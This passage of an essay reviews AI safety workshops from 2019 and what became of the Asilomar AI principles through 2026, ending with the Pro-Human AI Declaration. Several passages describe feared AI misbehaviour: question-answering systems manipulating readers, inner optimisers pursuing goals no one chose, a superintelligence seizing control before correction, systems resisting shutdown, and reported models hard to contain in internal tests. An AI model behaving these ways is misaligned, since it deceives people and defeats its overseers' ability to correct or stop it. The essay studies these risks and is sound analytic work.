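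Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute questioned whether anyone needed a general agent. People want services, such as translation or design, and Drexler's framework of "comprehensive AI services" would provide each one with a system that has a bounded task, limited resources and limited time. The services would include designing better AI, so AI could still accelerate its own progress without any single machine having plans of its own. Krueger stressed that the framework was a way to think about safety problems and did not solve them. It looks less accurate as a forecast now that the leading companies sell general-purpose agents, though customers may want a whole job done without wanting a machine that has its own long-term aims.

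### Embedded agents, vases and boxes

The other half of the workshop was more theoretical. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that reinforcement learning wrongly assumes that an agent sits outside its environment and interacts with it only through a fixed channel. This is roughly true of a chess program but not of a robot in a building, because the computer that stores the robot's reward is in the building too. A real agent is smaller than the world it has to model, is made of the same kind of parts, and can reason about and change itself. MIRI called the study of such agents "embedded agency". It includes the problem with Löb's theorem that the grantees had discussed in 2017, which arises when an agent reasons about a successor like itself.

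Viktoriya Krakovna discussed side effects, which Krueger's summary defines as disruptions unnecessary for the agent's objective. For example, a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase is in the way. Delivering the box earns a reward of 1, but going around the vase reduces the reward by 0.1. If there is no penalty for breaking the vase, the robot goes straight through it, because 1 is more than 0.9.

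Krakovna's measure, relative reachability, penalises the robot for making situations harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. In a simplified version, the room has four possible situations: the box is on the near or the far side, and the vase is whole or broken. If the robot does nothing, all four remain reachable. If it breaks the vase, the two with a whole vase can no longer be reached, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. The direct route now scores 0.5 and the detour still scores 0.9. Breaking eggs for an omelette also incurs a penalty, but the value of the omelette can outweigh it if the designer has weighted the penalty sensibly.

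The harder part is choosing the baseline for comparison. If the baseline is the room as it was at the start, the robot has a reason to stop a person from cooking the eggs, because cooking changes the room too. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, the robot has a reason to undo its own good work. In Krueger's example, a robot fetches a notebook from the rain and then pours water on it, because the notebook would have been wet without the robot. Krakovna's answer was to compare each step with doing nothing at that step. Once the notebook is indoors, doing nothing leaves it dry, so the robot no longer has a reason to pour water on it.

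Krueger reported that this version met all four of Krakovna's requirements but might be impossible to compute in practice. Even a house with 30 objects, each either whole or broken, has more than a billion possible situations.

Ramana Kumar, who by then worked at DeepMind, brought back the proof-based approach in a more modest form. An AI system that only answers questions, if rewarded for correct answers, may learn to give answers that make themselves come true or that manipulate the reader. Stuart Armstrong's proposed fix was to erase some answers before anyone reads them and reward the system only for those, so that no rewarded answer could have influenced a reader. Kumar had proved that software for such a system was correct down to the machine code, but had not yet done the same for the hardware.

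That was clear progress since 2017, when Kumar and Fallenstein had only a partial proof for an agent in a toy world. But the new proof covers only the box around the AI and the timing of its rewards, and it assumes that someone can later check the answer to each question without having seen the AI's answer. Krueger noted that the grantees' larger doubt, about what to prove, was still unresolved.

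### Would AGI pursue a single long-term goal?

Whether much of this work was necessary depended on the chance of ending up with a machine that optimises the world for one long-term goal, the subject of many of the classic fears about AI. At the workshop, Rohin Shah, Peter Eckersley and Anna Salamon debated whether there was still much chance of this, assuming that people at gatherings like theirs had agreed not to build such a machine. Krueger moderated the debate.

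According to Krueger, they spent a good deal of time on "inner optimisers". Training searches for a system that scores well, and a system that pursues a goal of its own can do so. That goal can arise without anyone choosing it, and it may match the intended one only in situations that came up in training. If this is likely, an agreement not to build optimisers would not help much, because developers could break it without noticing.

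They also asked whether companies would have a financial reason to build AI that pursues long-term goals. A company might pay more for an AI that plans for years of profit than for one that follows today's instructions. But an employer who wants good quarterly results might not want a machine that would stop the employer from interfering with those results. The third topic was whether AGI could respect the autonomy of other agents instead of optimising. This idea is attractive, but it needs an account of what counts as respect when one party is much more persuasive than the other.

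Krueger gives no verdict in the summary. The argument about inner optimisers seems the most serious of the three, because the outcome it describes could happen without anyone wanting it. But in 2019 it rested mostly on reasoning about what training might produce, with little evidence from trained systems.

### Strategy: advice for Bob

Participants in the strategy workshop first considered what advice they would give "Bob", who leads a company trying to build AGI. They worked through scenarios that varied in how AGI was developed, how it was deployed, and what the world looked like. They then role-played futures that ranged from probable to surprising.

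In *Strategy Workshop Summary*, Cussins reported that players felt frustrated by a lack of tools, even when their characters seemed to hold great power, and by poor coordination between sectors and within groups, which made it hard to act decisively. More encouragingly, channels for monitoring and communication gave players more ability to act, and the major powers had reasons to cooperate, both to gain the benefits of AGI and to prevent catastrophe.

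I would not lean heavily on the second of these.

The players had come to a conference about cooperation on AI safety, so they were probably more willing to cooperate than the ministers and executives whose roles they played. Their frustrations are therefore better evidence than any cooperation they achieved, because they had good reason to want coordination and still found it hard.

The workshop produced ten proposed actions. Some were modest, such as more targeted conferences, better documentation of how machine-learning models perform, and a search for early policy wins that would carry over to more advanced systems. Others were more ambitious:

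- Anonymous markets for whistleblowing would help information about dangerous projects to get out.
- AI organisations would find credible ways to signal that others can trust them. The Asilomar principle on cutting corners had lacked any such signal.
- Private regulators would oversee AI companies under a new governance regime. Such firms might keep up with the technology better than a government agency, but if companies can choose their regulator, they may choose a lenient one.

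Like the Asilomar principles, the list in Cussins's summary does not name who should carry out each action. On the final morning, all the participants voted electronically to rank the conference's action items. Gronlund's page lists the vote but not its result, so the ranking is not part of the conference's public record.

### Six reasons to worry

Richard Ngo, then a research engineer on DeepMind's AGI safety team, left the conference struck by how much attendees' reasons for concern varied. Ngo had taken them for different sides of one idea, but now counted at least six arguments, any of which a person could accept while rejecting the rest:

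1. A superintelligence would behave as if it were maximising some function. Nobody can write down the right one, and a machine with the wrong one would take control before anyone could correct it.
2. Even with a perfect description of what people want, nobody knows how to make a machine try to do it. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, and humans ended up wanting many other things.
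3. AI that needs no great breakthrough could come to dominate the economy. Competition would punish anyone who slowed down to align it, and its decisions would become too complex for people to correct.
4. No human being is safe with absolute power over very long periods, so an AI that faithfully carries out someone's values is not enough.
5. People could misuse AI that works exactly as intended, for new weapons or permanent surveillance, or make catastrophic mistakes with it.
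6. AGI will have such large effects that it deserves attention even if nobody can yet say what will go wrong.

Ngo was mostly not reassured that so many arguments pointed the same way. Weak arguments are easy to produce, and when a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, people may have decided on the conclusion first. Ngo called this weak evidence and offered a counterexample. Before nuclear weapons existed, the members of a movement could have worried about deliberate use, accidents, an unexpectedly large chain reaction or political instability, and they would have been right to worry despite their different reasons. Ngo's main conclusion was that the AI safety community was "still confused about the very problem we are facing".

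The number of arguments matters more if they are independent. Suppose each of the six has a 10% chance of being sound. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If they are either all sound or all unsound, it is still 10%. The actual chance is somewhere in between, since Ngo thought that most of the six grew out of the first, while the misuse argument, for example, doesn't require a machine with goals of its own.

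The variety of arguments would support the suspicion of motivated reasoning only if people who lost one argument took up another without becoming any less worried. Shah gave up the first argument and stayed in the field, but Shah's research also changed, which is consistent with an honest change of mind. Ngo's list cannot settle the question because it was a personal classification, with no count of how many attendees held each view or had switched between them.

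Researchers in a field can disagree without being confused, since six people can each have a clear idea of a different danger. The charge of confusion is stronger when they call all six dangers "AI safety" and don't say which one they are working on, because the remedies differ. A penalty for side effects, for instance, may help with a machine that pursues the wrong goal, but it doesn't prevent misuse, since someone who wants the machine to break a vase can turn the penalty off. Ngo wanted research agendas to state which problem they addressed and what they assumed.

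## What became of the Asilomar principles, 2017 to 2026

People signed the principles for several years and then stopped. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reports more than 3,800 signatories as of August 2018. By June 2023 there were 5,720 signatories, including 1,797 AI or robotics researchers. The institute's *FLI Open Letters*, a list that runs to February 2024, gives the same total.

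### Three resolutions in California

The principles had their biggest political success in California in 2018. Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the state Assembly, proposed a resolution, ACR 215, declaring the Legislature's support for all 23 as "guiding values" for AI development and policy. LegiScan's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists 73 sponsors from both parties and a Senate vote of 39 to 0 on 30 August. Such a resolution expresses an opinion and binds nobody. In its announcement that year, FLI called the vote historic but acknowledged that the principles created no enforceable policy.

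In June 2023, Assembly member Josh Hoover introduced a second, almost identical resolution, ACR 96. The Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August, and the Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee nine days later but never adopted it. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024, probably because the two-year session ended that day. But CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) lists it as failed, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* as "Engrossed - Dead", which means that it passed one house and went no further. Open States' *ACR 96* (2023), which takes its data from the Legislature's website, shows no action after the referral.

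Unanimity on ACR 96 was easy to reach. No organisation registered support or opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). The committee's analysis describes the principles as intended to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, although none of the 23 mentions profits or companies. The general wording that critics had complained about in 2017 let legislators read their own aims into the principles.

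A third resolution quoted principle 20, on managing advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and urged the federal government to halt the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It reached the Assembly's privacy committee on 11 May 2023 and got no further (CalMatters, 2023). Two months later the same committee voted 10 to 0 to approve ACR 96, which only endorsed the principles.

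### Influence and resemblance

The Future of Life Institute describes the principles as "broadly recognized as formative" for many later efforts in AI ethics and governance, but doesn't name any. An obvious candidate is the AI principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Like the Asilomar principles, they call for AI that is safe throughout its life cycle, respects human rights and spreads its benefits widely.

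The similarity between the Asilomar and OECD principles is weak evidence of influence. FLI had compiled its own list from earlier reports, so both documents could have drawn on the same ideas. Ideas distinctive to Asilomar, such as the principles on self-improving systems and superintelligence, would be better evidence, but the OECD adopted none of them.

The principles' influence is easier to trace in academic work. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six prominent lists of AI principles to find what they had in common. It collected 47 principles, 18 of them from Asilomar, and reduced them to five: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and "explicability", meaning that people can understand how a system works and who answers for it. Luciano Floridi also sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines rest on four very similar principles.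 The Asilomar text therefore did feed into European policy, but in a much diluted form. Four of the five headings come from medical ethics and would probably have emerged without Asilomar. *AI4People* also left out Asilomar's five research principles, including race avoidance, as too specific to academia and industry.

### Do such principles change what people do?

Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 sets of guidelines, including Asilomar's, in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020). Accountability, privacy and fairness appeared in about 80% of them. Hagendorff noted that these are also the problems engineers can most easily address with technical fixes, while the guidelines mostly neglected the hidden labour behind AI and its environmental impact. Hagendorff's larger complaint was that almost none of the guidelines had any means of enforcement, so developers could ignore them without consequence.

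Hagendorff's best evidence came from an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018). They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that called for an ethical decision. Only some participants first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to their answers.

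This does not quite refute Patrick Lin's defence from 2017, that norms can work through public shame, because someone answering a questionnaire alone has no reputation at stake. A public list of principles can also give outsiders a standard to hold a company to, even if it changes nobody's mind. But the standard has to be definite enough for people to agree on when a company has broken it.

### Three principles against the events of 2026

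**Race avoidance (5).** AI developers have plainly not avoided a race, as this principle's heading calls for. Anthony Aguirre, by then FLI's president, told Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, that former colleagues now ran large corporations and were trying to reach AGI before their rivals. Early in 2026 Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over the use of Anthropic's AI in lethal autonomous weapons without human oversight. OpenAI secured its own Pentagon contract during the dispute. Whatever OpenAI's terms were, a company that refuses a customer's terms can evidently lose business to a competitor within days.

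Under the heading, the principle is only that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. There has been some cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems and published the results. But in November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies held unreleased models that had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Those are decisions by individual companies, and a rival can undercut them. The principle is too vague to tell whether anyone has broken it, because it never identified the standards.

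**Autonomous weapons (18).** The principle that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided" is easier to judge, and it is not being kept. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Preparations for using the weapons are moving faster than the rules. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work by October 2027, DefenseScoop reported in December 2026.

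Most of the blame lies with governments, which never signed the principles. FLI seems to have recognised that the wording gave individuals little to do. Its Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge of 2018 committed signatories to the view that nobody should let a machine decide to take a human life. A weapons engineer can break that pledge, whereas it is hard to see how one engineer could break principle 18.

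**Self-improving AI (22).** This principle covered nothing that existed in 2017, but it now has a fairly clear subject. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A machine that does AI research can help design its successor, and OpenAI is building one deliberately, so the principle's limitation to systems "designed to" improve themselves is less of a loophole than it was.

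OpenAI has safety measures, but no outside body is responsible for judging whether they are as strict as the principle requires. If Axios is right that the models are hard to contain, the measures are probably not strict enough for a system that speeds up its own development. This suggests that OpenAI has breached the principle but doesn't prove it.

### From conditions to a prohibition

FLI itself lost patience with principles of this kind. In an open letter of March 2023, it called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI quoted principle 20 in the letter and said that the planning and management it called for were not happening. The California pause resolution copied this argument nearly word for word. FLI was citing its own document as the accepted standard, but the criticism was fair because several of the laboratories'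 leaders had signed that document. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused.

In 2025 FLI went further with its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable. By June 2026 FLI counted 134,015 signatures.

Principle 23 had left companies to judge for themselves whether their superintelligence would benefit everyone. The 2025 statement would bar everyone from building it until scientists and the public judge that it should go ahead. FLI had asked a panel in 2019 whether to build superintelligence at all, and the statement's answer is no, at least for now.

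Nobody has settled what share of which scientists would make a consensus under the 2025 conditions, or how to measure buy-in, and governments would have to enforce a prohibition. The statement also dropped principle 23's requirement that superintelligence benefit all of humanity, so its conditions would allow a safe, controllable and popular superintelligence that worked for the benefit of a single company.

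### New Orleans, January 2026

FLI does not seem to have held another conference in the format of San Juan, Asilomar and Puerto Rico after 2019. The selection of events on its website includes an Augmented Intelligence Summit in California in March 2019, and in 2024 it ran "AI Safety Breakfasts" in Paris, each with a guest such as Stuart Russell or Yoshua Bengio. FLI invited a very different group when it next gathered people to write principles.

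About 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel from 26 to 28 January 2026. Nguyen puts the meeting in early January, but the declaration gives the later dates. Max Tegmark, who had invited several of the participants, had already tried out the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan. According to Nguyen, the participants included church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists and organisers from the left of the Democratic Party, and nobody had known who else was coming. In *Keep the Future Human*, Richardson describes Aguirre's opening talk, given seven years after a conference called Beneficial AGI. Aguirre argued that companies were in a "race to replace" people, and that the goal should be human-centred AI rather than AGI for its own sake.

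The meeting ratified the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI released on 4 March. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the declaration's authors wrote it over several workshops before the final gathering. These authors included people who were not in New Orleans, such as Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers. FLI wrote the preamble. Signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the 33 principles.

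Aguirre told Nguyen that this was not an attempt to redo Asilomar. Still, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reuses some of the old wording, and the changes are informative:

| Subject | Asilomar, 2017 | New Orleans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating decisions to AI | Humans should choose how and whether to do it | The same, plus a demand that humanity stay in control |
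| Harm caused by AI | It should be possible to find out why | It should also be possible to find out who is responsible |
| Prosperity | Share it broadly, to benefit all humanity | Share it broadly, with no AI monopolies and no bailouts |
| Self-improving AI | Strict safety and control measures | No systems designed to improve themselves autonomously |
| Superintelligence | Only for shared ideals and everyone's benefit | Prohibited until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in |
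| Legal status of AI | A question for research | No legal personhood |
| Autonomous weapons | Avoid an arms race | No AI control of weapons of mass destruction |

The word "must" appears in 15 of the declaration's 33 principles, but in only three of the Asilomar principles. The declaration is much clearer about who has to act. For example, it says that executives should face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm and that chatbots must be tested before release, as drugs are. Its ban on monopolies partly fills the gap in the 2025 statement. One group of its principles deals with children, families and emotional dependence on chatbots, which hardly came up in 2017.

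The row on weapons is the exception. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, recalled that participants quickly agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons. But the declaration has no principle specifically on such weapons, so it is narrower than its predecessor on this subject.

The Asilomar principles asked researchers and developers to behave well, whereas the declaration is aimed at voters and legislators. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a petition by a campaigning group that hopes to make it the largest public campaign on AI in history, and FLI planned to spend up to $8 million on related advertising. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists more than 40 supporting organisations, including teachers' and actors' unions, evangelical groups and Public Citizen, a consumer organisation. Hardin's list of individual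 endorsers includes both Bannon and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama.

Tegmark and Aguirre helped to organise both efforts. Russell, who was on Asilomar's organising committee, and Bengio, who spoke there, endorsed the declaration. Meredith Whittaker, now president of the Signal Foundation, also endorsed it, and Conn lists her among the Asilomar participants.

FLI deliberately left out the heads of the large AI companies. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate interests had always ended up dominating other meetings because of their size and money. FLI's event page lists no major developer, but it does list the chief executive of an AI safety start-up, so Nguyen's statement that nobody from the industry was invited is slightly too strong.

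The least popular position in the declaration had the approval of 94% of the participants. At Asilomar, a 90% threshold had probably made the text more general, but the choice of participants seems to have mattered more than the voting rule. In New Orleans, proposals as specific as prison for executives won more support than Asilomar had required, most likely because the people who stood to lose from them were not there to vote.

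FLI also commissioned a poll, and according to Nguyen even the least popular statements had 69% support. This suggests that the participants' views were fairly close to the public's. However, the Asilomar principles had been popular too, and people can easily agree that humanity must stay in control of AI when the question leaves out the possible drawbacks.

Aguirre argued in 2017 that developers know what AI systems can do. That knowledge would have helped with parts of the declaration. It rules out systems designed to "autonomously self-improve", yet Richardson reports that Aguirre described Anthropic's Claude as already able to write and improve its own code. An engineer in the room might have asked whether that made Claude illegal, and if not, how much human involvement would be enough. They might also have pointed out that banning systems that resist shutdown is easier than building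 systems that don't resist it, as the work on off-switches had shown.

On the other hand, FLI had already tried working with the industry. Several of the most powerful people in AI came to Asilomar, and their agreement did not prevent the race. If companies won't restrain themselves, the next step is to persuade legislators to restrain them, and a teachers' union and a network of churches are more useful for that than another chief executive's signature. Leaving out the industry was therefore a reasonable way to write a political demand. But turning that demand into law will require technical definitions, and much of the expertise needed to write them is inside the companies that FLI left out.
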